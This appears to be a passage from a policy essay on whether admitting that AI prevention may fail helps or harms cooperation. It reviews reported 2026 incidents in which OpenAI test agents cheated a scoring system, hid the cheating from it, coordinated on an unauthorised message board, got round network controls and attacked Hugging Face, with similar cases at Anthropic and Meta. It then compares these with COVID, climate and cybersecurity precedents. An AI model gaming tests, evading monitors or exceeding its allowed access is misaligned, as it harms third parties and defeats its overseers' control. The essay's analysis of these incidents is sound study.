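Comparing the effort of researchers who expect failure with that of researchers who don't can be misleading, because worry about AI makes people more likely both to expect failure and to work on preventing it. Pessimism can therefore appear to motivate people even when it discourages them.

Imagine 1,000 people who are worried about AI and 1,000 who aren't. Most of the worried people expect prevention to fail, and most of the others don't. Within each group, expecting failure makes people less likely to work on AI safety:

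| Share who work on AI safety | Worried | Not worried | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect failure | 240 of 800 (30%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 242 of 900 (27%) |
| Don't expect failure | 80 of 200 (40%) | 36 of 900 (4%) | 116 of 1,100 (11%) |

A survey that did not account for worry would show that pessimists were about two and a half times as likely as others to work on AI safety. But if expecting failure is the reason pessimists in each group are less likely to do this work, then without that expectation 440 of these 2,000 people would do it, instead of 358.

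The work itself may also make people pessimistic, since someone who spends years on alignment sees many promising ideas fail. To separate these effects, researchers would have to survey people when they first take an interest in AI safety, asking how worried they are and whether they expect prevention to fail, and then follow them for several years, including those who leave.

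## What followed the disclosures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations admitted that AI systems had broken out of tests and attacked real computers. Researchers, companies and governments then had to decide how to respond, so the following months provide some evidence of whether bad news about AI helps or harms cooperation. The evidence is rough because the admissions came together with the incidents, AI was improving quickly at the same time, and we can't observe what would have happened if the companies had kept quiet. But people who change course usually explain why, so we can at least check whether they cited the incidents, a forecast of more incidents, or neither.

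### What the companies admitted

The largest incident took place in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could attack software when the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring system would reject it, so they carried on without improving their scores.

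OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents worked on ways to hide their cheating from the scoring system but rarely seemed to want to deceive people. OpenAI restricted the inquiry to the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, so the investigators couldn't judge the company's safeguards or its planned repairs.

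The breach claim from the first section is therefore documented, but the incident doesn't quite establish the escape claim. In early July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the affected server to deal with an outage and a security problem. This also wiped the agents' message board, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. The staff weren't trying to remove the board, and the people leading the response didn't realise that it existed, so its return doesn't show that the agents could keep going despite efforts to stop them. When a security alert revealed suspicious activity on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs, and it reports no difficulty in doing so.

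Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that three of its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. The UK's AI Security Institute also recorded agents taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, a reprinted Bloomberg editorial, lists these cases and blames people for the OpenAI breach, because OpenAI had switched off the normal safeguards and supplied the tools.

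OpenAI's figures partly support the editorial. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, and an internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. It is only moderately comforting that each mistake is fixable if a leading developer can overlook such signs for weeks.

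### Who responded, and what they said had moved them

These are the main responses in order, with the reasons that the people behind them gave:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees ask Washington for ways to slow AI development | AI may soon automate AI research |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training | The breach, and the abilities of its next model |
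| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Companies are racing to build self-improving AI |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower progress | Self-improving AI, the breach, and the danger of a worse one |
| 14 September | Donald Trump rejects new guardrails | Competition with China |
| Late September | The US and China agree on a hotline for AI incidents | Future incidents, at least by implication |
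| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Safety and public confidence |
| 15 October | Anthropic gives METR access like an employee's | Amodei's promise, the accord, and more powerful models |

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, but the letter was about a different risk. Its stated concern, reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that automated AI research could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results. Anthropic's endorsement likewise cited its own June research on self-improving AI, not the breach. The letter had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and the chief scientists of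 OpenAI and Meta.

More than a thousand people at competing companies probably didn't organise such a letter from scratch in a week. The breach may have persuaded some of them to sign, but that is a guess.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the signatories' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, because they accept that no company can risk slowing down alone. If they would prefer that everyone slowed down, though, the situation is closer to an assurance game, in which a public letter is useful. The letter showed staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all at the same moment, that many of their competitors' staff wanted the same thing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the next day that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

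Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in a series of social media posts that accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reported that the posts had more than 170 million views by 14 September. Coxon put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at 10 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put it above 10 per cent, but according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026), he considered the risk from current models low. In the press accounts, both men were worried about where self-improving AI would lead, and the summer's incidents were only background.

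In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has recently become much better at helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which he asks every leading company to treat as though it had happened to them. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet.

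He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

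Competitors replied quickly, but their replies were less extensive than the headlines suggested. Altman agreed that progress needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would do little about an AI that breaks out during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

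### What OpenAI stopped doing

OpenAI's pauses have the clearest link to an incident. On 26 August, it said that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release, and had moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards to both the breach and the capabilities of its next model, Astra.

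OpenAI later said it had restarted the large run after two days. In late September it announced another pause, covering training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed its internet restrictions a few days earlier. OpenAI had by then publicly agreed with Amodei about pacing, but in both cases it stopped work after its own models had misbehaved. This suggests that incidents in a company's own laboratory influence it more than general warnings do. However, two pauses at one company are weak evidence, and an incident may also make an expensive delay easier to justify to staff and investors.

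OpenAI strengthened both prevention and preparedness after the breach, even though it accepts that more incidents are likely. It called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that future incidents may not resemble it. It also expects other companies' models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon. For prevention, it is doing alignment work, training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. For preparedness, it expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Critics of the concession would expect a company in this position to put less effort into prevention. OpenAI's account of its own conduct doesn't show how much it spends on each, but there is no sign that preparedness has replaced prevention.

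When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the leading American models refused its requests and it had to use a Chinese model instead, according to the Bloomberg editorial. The safeguards that stop criminals from using AI for hacking also made it harder for the victim to respond. This conflict between prevention and response differs from the earlier example with a single government, where preparedness made prevention less valuable. The editorial proposes giving defenders access to the best models while placing tighter limits on features that allow large attacks.

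### Agreements between governments and companies

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the whole arrangement. They also promised to make sure their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. That promise would probably not have been so prominent without the summer's breaches, so the incidents evidently influenced the accord, even if the speeches were about other things.

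The one-page accord creates no new law. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. At the same event, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company that mainly wants to reassure people has good reason to hire an auditor but much less reason to publicise the findings.

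Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force must report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around early February 2027. The force's stated purpose is to keep the United States in the lead, so its report may focus more on competition than on control.

The agreement with China is perhaps the most surprising, because neither government wanted to slow down. In late September, when Trump hosted Xi Jinping, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks about AI. A hotline makes sense only if both governments think incidents will happen, but neither had to announce that prevention would fail in order to agree to one. It would have been useful to the players in the RAND exercises, who needed to know whether China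 or a rogue AI had attacked Los Angeles.

Members of Congress went further on both prevention and preparedness. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest form of prevention, a bill to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety limits and to permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill, mostly about preparedness, that would require developers to keep the ability to turn their models off and allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. Legislators were therefore considering both approaches at once, which doesn't fit the fear that talk of rogue AIs would make them stop trying to prevent any. But sponsoring a bill takes little commitment, and many never become law.

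Some of what looks like a response to OpenAI's disclosure of the breach in July began earlier, so counting all the later cooperation as a result would overstate the disclosure's effect. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies became public at the end of September, but Axios reported that it was under way before the disclosure. On 14 July, a week before the disclosure, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body to set standards and test the most powerful models. In June, the president had already ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before their release.

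### The people who refused

Trump rejected Amodei's call for restraint within two days. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for public worry about AI and data centres, and said that China was the only one happy about it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". That remark expresses the fear of falling behind described in the section on rivals, which is enough to explain his refusal. Nothing he is reported to have said suggests that the warning made him fatalistic.

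He opposed slowing development, but he also accepted checks that did not slow it. The day before his refusal, he had acknowledged that AI needed some regulation, and two weeks after it he signed an accord that commits companies to outside evaluation.

China replied that Amodei's plan came from a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The complaint is understandable, because Amodei wants cooperation with China but also wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. Beijing objected to the policy that came with the warning, not to the warning that AI might escape control. Xi himself had warned in July of the need to prevent that. Bengio's network of defensive laboratories, which would keep its methods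 secret from other countries, could meet a similar response.

Zuckerberg doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, was also critical. Both have a commercial interest in rapid development, though that doesn't make them wrong. Meta and Nvidia still took part in the White House agreement. As with Trump, people who reject a slowdown may still agree to audits, so opposing one form of cooperation doesn't mean opposing all of them.

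Others thought the alarm was a commercial tactic, a view close to the charge of "doom trolling". Alberto mentions readers who saw Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's initial public offering. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* confirms that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork for the offering. A slowdown could also benefit Anthropic and OpenAI, which Alberto regards as well ahead of everyone else, because a limit on progress that all companies obeyed would help them keep their lead.

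Those motives don't make the warning false, and they explain some of the responses better than others. A company that wanted publicity could have just written an essay. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to give outsiders desks and access to its internal systems. The amount of access it actually gave is therefore a better guide to its sincerity than the essay's wording.

### What survived until December

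Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to keep its promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company uses outsiders because it wants to be accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. It adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions, and that METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

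Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that in negotiations both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more flexible. Other evaluators still have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which makes some experts worry about the evaluators' independence.

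In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the commitment had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He called it an excellent commitment and approved of letting evaluators in, but thought that the need to protect intellectual property had stopped companies from giving the full access they had promised. That seems a fair judgement. Still, a report from evaluators who have seen inside a competitor can do more than a promise to give a company some of the confidence it needs to show restraint, provided that the competitor can't quietly edit the report.

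The companies made far less visible progress on slowing down together. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and described several voluntary steps by Anthropic towards these principles. By then, the harder of the three steps from September had generally seen less progress. Anthropic had begun the first, companies and the government had agreed on parts of the second but not on a speed limit, and on the third, the US and China had set up a hotline but had not agreed to any restraint.

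### Warnings that leave the outcome open

Almost none of the people in this account conceded that rogue AIs will exist. The employees wrote that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Coxon's 10 per cent estimate leaves a 90 per cent chance that humanity survives the decade. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. All of them warned of a danger that people could still avoid and named the kind of action that would help. In the terms of the fear research, their warnings combined a strong threat with fairly high response efficacy. Hinton's forecast in August that AIs would become better at escaping was closer to a concession, but none of the main responses seems to have relied on it.

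Amodei's November essay comes closer to conceding that rogue AIs will exist than it first appears to. He criticizes people who treat AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and insists that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. But he grants that nobody can reduce it to zero, though the right choices could make it very small. He also assumes that many groups will be able to build powerful AI and that some may do it carelessly. Much like Bengio, he wants well-made AI systems to help defend against the ones those careless groups build.

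These statements go quite a long way towards conceding that rogue AIs will exist, because small risks add up across many developers and years. If each of 100 developers kept its yearly chance of producing a rogue AI to 0.1 per cent (an invented figure), the chance of at least one within ten years would be about 63 per cent. Amodei could have said so in the same essay without contradicting himself, but he chose to emphasise that people's choices matter.

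Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for his September essay. Their support shows that rival company heads can publicly agree with a frightening warning when it comes with a plan, but not that they would have reacted worse to the blunter version. We also don't know what they would have done without an essay. Altman had already spoken of the need to slow down six weeks earlier, and he said in September that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

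SecureWorld, a publication for security professionals, used Coxon's resignation to advise readers that they didn't have to settle the argument about superintelligence before asking their AI suppliers for a plan to deal with agents that exceed their permissions. It cited a report by Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that works on AI safety practices, which found that few leading developers had published plans for shutting down a model that resists control. So even an apocalyptic warning led some readers towards ordinary preparation, although one article doesn't show how common that was.

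### Events and words arrived together

Every admission in 2026 was also news of an event. When OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, people learned both that such attacks were possible and that OpenAI was willing to admit to one. Either could explain any change in their attitudes. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July, so the public knew of the attack for five days before OpenAI's admission, but five days in midsummer is far too short for a useful comparison.

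The political reaction grew slowly, which suggests that public statements had some effect apart from the events themselves. The breach was public in July, but most members of the August focus groups had never heard of it. The Straits Times traces the panic of mid-September to the breach and Coxon's posts together. A resignation with an alarming explanation seems to have drawn attention to events that were already several weeks old. But METR's findings about 700 attacking agents, OpenAI's own report and more powerful models also came out in those weeks. Attention also doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. In the climate experiment, the gloomy message that people most wanted to share reduced support for policy among people with weaker belief in climate change.

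Because so many commitments were voluntary, companies could also promise what they already intended to do. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so giving it an office extended an existing relationship. If Anthropic would have done this anyway by the spring, the events of the summer only made it happen sooner. A promise that is easy to keep is little evidence of how a company will behave when keeping it becomes difficult. The accord's signatories face no legal penalty for ignoring it, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many of them intend to follow it.

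The security reviews at other AI companies are easier to connect to an admission. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's news prompted other companies to review the security of their own tests, and that Anthropic and Meta then found previously unknown breaches. Anthropic's models had already broken into three organisations, but this had changed nothing at Anthropic because no one there had noticed. By late July, OpenAI had described a failure, and Anthropic's staff knew what to look for.

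This is good evidence that candour about a particular incident can help companies protect themselves and each other. It is much weaker evidence that conceding that rogue AIs will exist would help. Engineers who hear how a competitor's agents got onto the internet can immediately search their own records for the same thing, whereas a general warning that some AIs will escape one day gives them no particular records to check.

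## Earlier cases in which experts said prevention would fail

Almost nobody involved in the events of 2026 said outright that prevention would fail. Experts on epidemics, the climate, computer security and nuclear weapons have said so about their own fields, and enough time has passed to see what governments and companies did next.

### COVID-19 in February and March 2020

In public health, containment means keeping a disease from spreading by isolating the sick, tracing the people they met and restricting travel. On 4 February, Sandman (2020), an American risk communication consultant, urged officials to stop saying that containment would "work" against the new coronavirus. He thought it could slow a pandemic a little and allow time to prepare, but couldn't stop one.

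Later that month, in *Yes, it is past time to say “pandemic”* (2020), he and his colleague Jody Lanard asked officials to say that the virus would probably become pandemic and to admit that nobody knew how severe it would be. They also wanted officials to explain that after containment ended, most quarantines and contact tracing would stop and measures such as cancelling mass events would begin.

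Unlike critics of the concession about AI, Lanard and Sandman worried about the effects of promising too much. They thought promising to stop the virus encouraged harsh measures against travellers and diverted resources from slowing it and preparing for its arrival. They listed many things people could do, such as getting extra prescription medicines, training colleagues to cover for each other and practising not touching their faces. They argued that people with something useful to do feel less helpless and find it easier to face alarming news. Researchers who study fear say much the same about efficacy, though Lanard and Sandman drew partly on conversations with friends and family.

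On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said that wider spread in the United States was "not so much a question of if, but when" (Santhanam, 2020). The country then had only 14 confirmed cases, not counting people the government had brought home from abroad, and no known spread within communities (CDC, 2020). Messonnier said that the CDC would keep trying to contain the virus for as long as was practical while also preparing to limit its impact. She had told her children to expect significant disruption and had then asked their school superintendent about plans for teaching online.

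President Trump contradicted her the next day, saying he didn't think the spread was inevitable. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), worried that some countries had "decided there's nothing they can do" and warned that this belief would quickly become a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Fletcher (2020), in *‘We Need To Fight …Now’*. He pointed to China, which had reported only 143 new cases in a day, and to South Korea, where new cases seemed to be falling.

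When the WHO (2020) called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, Tedros said that misusing the word could lead to "unjustified acceptance that the fight is over". He expected cases and deaths to keep climbing, but insisted that every country could still change the course of the pandemic. Like Messonnier, he wanted both prevention and preparedness, though he was more hopeful about suppressing the virus and less willing to say that it would spread despite efforts to stop it.

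Governments responded very differently:

| Country | What officials admitted | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | On 8 February, that tracing every contact would be futile if the virus became widespread | Kept tracing contacts and putting them in quarantine |
| Australia | On 27 February, that it was operating as though there were already a pandemic | Activated an emergency plan and extended its ban on visitors from China |
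| United States | On 25 February, that spread was a matter of when | Kept its travel restrictions; the House of Representatives approved $8.3 billion in emergency funds about a week later |
| United Kingdom | In a 2011 strategy, that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible | Tried at first to slow the spread, then ordered a lockdown on 23 March |

Singapore's prime minister prepared people for a change of strategy before he needed one. In *PM Lee Hsien Loong on the COVID-19 situation in Singapore*, Lee (2020) told them they could all help by washing their hands, taking their temperature twice a day and seeing a doctor if they felt ill. He also reassured them about supplies, because some had rushed out the day before to buy noodles and toilet paper. Four weeks later Singapore had 117 cases, only 12 of them from the previous week.

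Lanard and Sandman had expected governments to drop most travel restrictions once they accepted that the virus would spread. Morrison (2020), in *Press Conference*, instead extended Australia's travel ban in the same announcement that a pandemic was "very much upon us", as Medical Xpress' *Australia warns virus pandemic now 'upon us'* (2020) reported. Three weeks later his government closed the border to almost all foreigners. Admitting that the world had failed to contain the virus evidently gave Australia a reason to try harder to contain it at home.

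The American response is harder to judge. The House voted 415 to 2 for its emergency bill, which mostly funded vaccines, treatments and supplies, but Messonnier's briefing was only one of many pieces of bad news that week. The government also lacked the means to carry out the strategy she described. Only 12 state and local health departments could run the CDC's test when she spoke. Officials mainly tested people who had travelled to affected areas or met a known patient, so they could not isolate the cases this testing missed.

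Britain provides the critics' best evidence. The government's 2011 strategy was for pandemic influenza, though officials meant it to be adaptable to other diseases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) reports that planners assumed half the population would fall ill and 2.5 per cent of those people would die without effective treatment. For a population of 67 million, this comes to 837,500 deaths. Planners aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 of them in the first 15 weeks. Officials who said Britain was well prepared meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them.

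Matt Hancock, the health secretary during the pandemic, called this a "flawed doctrine" and thought it a much bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. He had been in charge of the strategy since 2018, so he had an interest in blaming the doctrine. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry largely agreed with him. It found that the planners had not adequately considered prevention, and that the strategy did not mention suppression, which means cutting infections enough that an epidemic shrinks. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) also reports that no government in the UK had adequately prepared for a national lockdown.

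The planners may well have been right that nobody could keep a new virus out of Britain, but they gave too little thought to how much a government could still do once it arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July.

But Britain was also too slow to admit that containment had failed. The BBC reports that the inquiry found it had failed by 12 March, and that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon it. The inquiry called this the wrong approach, given how far the virus had already spread. So Britain suffered both from a plan that gave up on prevention too early and from officials who continued one form of it, containment, for too long.

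We can't isolate the effect of an admission from these cases. Singapore had fought SARS, a related virus, in 2003, and Australia could close its borders more easily than most countries. Few members of the public would have read the British strategy, which was a planning document, so any harm came through the officials who used it. The similar danger with AI is that a government will write its emergency plans assuming that rogue AIs can't be prevented, and then have no plan for reducing their number. The response plans for AI described earlier mostly avoid this because many of their measures also help to prevent escapes.

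### Adapting to climate change

Greenhouse gases stay in the air so long that some warming was already unavoidable when governments began negotiating about it. People who wanted to prepare for this warming with sea walls, hardier crops and better flood warnings were therefore conceding that prevention would partly fail.

In his book *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore, then a US senator, called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", an arrogant faith that they would react in time. He feared that talk of adaptation would create moral hazard.

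His objection has a sound economic basis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country can spend 10 on emission cuts that prevent 30 units of harm worldwide, only 3 of them at home, or spend the same amount on a sea wall that prevents 12 units at home. A selfish government builds the wall and leaves emission cuts to other countries, although the cuts would do far more good. The single government discussed earlier had no such incentive, because it bore all the harm itself.

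Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) attacked this attitude in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, published in *Nature*. They gave three main reasons for taking adaptation seriously: past emissions had already committed the world to some change, poor countries were demanding help with it, and people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons that had little to do with emissions. In parts of the Philippines, for instance, groundwater pumping was making the land sink by several centimetres a year while the sea rose by only a few millimetres, so cutting emissions would barely have reduced the floods.

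Gore's side had some reason for suspicion, since two of the four writers, Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner, published an article later that year urging governments to abandon the Kyoto Protocol, the emissions treaty then in force. But they wanted to replace it with a climate policy that invested more in clean energy. Gore later wrote in *The Future* (2013) that he had been wrong not to see that governments had a moral duty to cut emissions and adapt to climate change at the same time.

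By then the taboo had largely gone. In 2010 governments agreed at Cancún that adaptation deserved the same priority as emission cuts. In the 2015 Paris Agreement they set a goal for adaptation alongside the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and recognised that deeper emission cuts would reduce the need to adapt. Many poor countries had emitted little but expected to suffer a great deal, so preparing for the warming that emission cuts would not prevent was part of what made cooperation worthwhile for them.

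The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, estimated that adaptation received only about 5 per cent of the world's climate finance in 2021 and 2022. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2023*, the UN Environment Programme said that the policies in place at the time of the Paris Agreement would have raised greenhouse gas emissions by 16 per cent by 2030, while those in place in 2023 would raise them by 3 per cent. So governments planned to do more about emissions after they had formally accepted adaptation. Cheaper solar panels probably explain much of the change, and a supporter of Gore's original view could still argue that governments would have done even more if adaptation had remained taboo.

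Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels also kept rising, from about 31 billion tonnes in 2007 to more than 37 billion in 2024, according to the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists. They had been rising for well over a century before anybody lifted the taboo, so the increase isn't good evidence that adaptation weakened prevention. The experiments on adaptation messages are better evidence, and they found little sign of moral hazard among the public.

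The climate case is a better guide to frequent, limited AI escapes than to a sudden and permanent loss of control. Nations have had decades to watch the climate change and adjust their policies, but they may have less time with AI.

### Assuming that hackers will get in

For a long time, companies relied mainly on firewalls to keep intruders out of their networks, and placed few restrictions on anyone who got past them. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who led the US National Security Agency's work on protecting government systems, said there was "no such thing as 'secure' any more" and that designers should assume adversaries would get in. In 2012 Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, told a security conference that there were only two types of companies, those that had been hacked and those that would be. Engineers at Microsoft and elsewhere called the resulting principle "assume breach".

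Some sellers of preventive products objected. Mark McLaughlin, who ran the security company Palo Alto Networks, argued in *Navigating the Digital Age* (2015), a guide for company directors, that prevention was possible if it meant making successful attacks rarer and more expensive. He had a commercial interest in his position, as did many of his opponents. Symantec, for example, was moving into services that detect and respond to attacks when Brian Dye, one of its executives, told the Wall Street Journal in 2014 that antivirus software was "dead".

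The US government adopted the principle after two serious incidents. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update, and the hackers used it to get into nine federal agencies. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. Days later President Biden issued an executive order that told federal agencies to plan for "zero trust", a way of designing networks that "assumes that a breach is inevitable or has likely already occurred".

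Despite this pessimistic premise, zero trust consists largely of prevention. Each time a person or program asks for data, the system checks who is asking, whether their device is safe and whether they are allowed to have the data. In January 2022 the White House budget office gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to introduce login methods that resist phishing, inventory their devices, and encrypt traffic even inside their own networks. All of these measures make it harder for an intruder to get further, and some also make it harder to get in.

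An organisation that believes its outer wall is perfect has no reason to build checks behind it, but those checks can stop most of the attackers who get through. If the wall stops 80 per cent of attackers and there is nothing behind it, 20 in 100 reach the sensitive data. If two inner checks each stop 80 per cent of the attackers who reach them, fewer than 1 in 100 gets that far. This calculation assumes that the three barriers fail independently. If one stolen administrator's password opened all three, the inner checks would be worthless.

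Spending on security rose in the years after experts made this concession. The research company Gartner put it at about $71 billion worldwide in 2014 and $193 billion in 2024, although its definition of the market changed in between. Gartner also said that buyers were moving towards detection and response, so prevention probably received a smaller share, but spending on it could still have risen. If prevention's share had dropped from 90 to 60 per cent (invented figures), the amount would have grown from about $64 billion to $116 billion. President Biden's budget requests for cybersecurity at civilian agencies also rose, from roughly $10 billion for 2022 to $13 billion for 2025. Nobody can say how much of these increases was due to the concession, because attacks also became more common and companies moved more of their business online.

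Defenders became much quicker at noticing intruders. The security company Mandiant reported that in 2011 the median intrusion it investigated had gone undiscovered for 416 days, compared with 11 days in 2024. These figures overstate the improvement, because ransomware gangs announce themselves when they demand payment.

Cooperation between organisations improved less clearly. In December 2020 the security company FireEye publicly admitted that hackers had breached its systems, and its investigation uncovered the SolarWinds attack. Similarly, in July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic and Meta to find breaches of their own. Congress had tried to encourage such disclosure in 2015 by protecting companies from lawsuits over the threat information they shared. But in 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of threat indicators shared through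 the government's automated system had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor had stopped using it.

By then everyone in the industry accepted that breaches would happen, but companies still had reasons to keep quiet about their own, such as embarrassment, lawsuits and falling share prices, so governments began to require disclosure. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but only once the government finishes the detailed rules, and it missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so. Since 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

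This is the closest of the four cases to the breach claim about AI, because both involve software that gets past controls. It suggests that engineers can assume failure and still put more work into prevention. But companies that lose data usually survive, and they bear much of the damage their carelessness causes. Both points may be false for a developer whose AI escapes and attacks somebody else.

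### The atomic scientists

Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb were telling the public that there could be no defence against it and that how to make it could not stay secret for long. They wanted people to conclude that only international control could save them.

Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, opened a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." *One World or None* (1946), a collection of essays by leading scientists, described what a single bomb would do to New York. That November the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein chaired, listed what it called facts about the bomb, including that no military defence existed or could be expected, and that preparing for atomic war was futile and would ruin society if attempted. Unlike most people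 who now concede that rogue AIs will exist, the committee rejected preparedness as well as defence, which left a treaty as the only hope.

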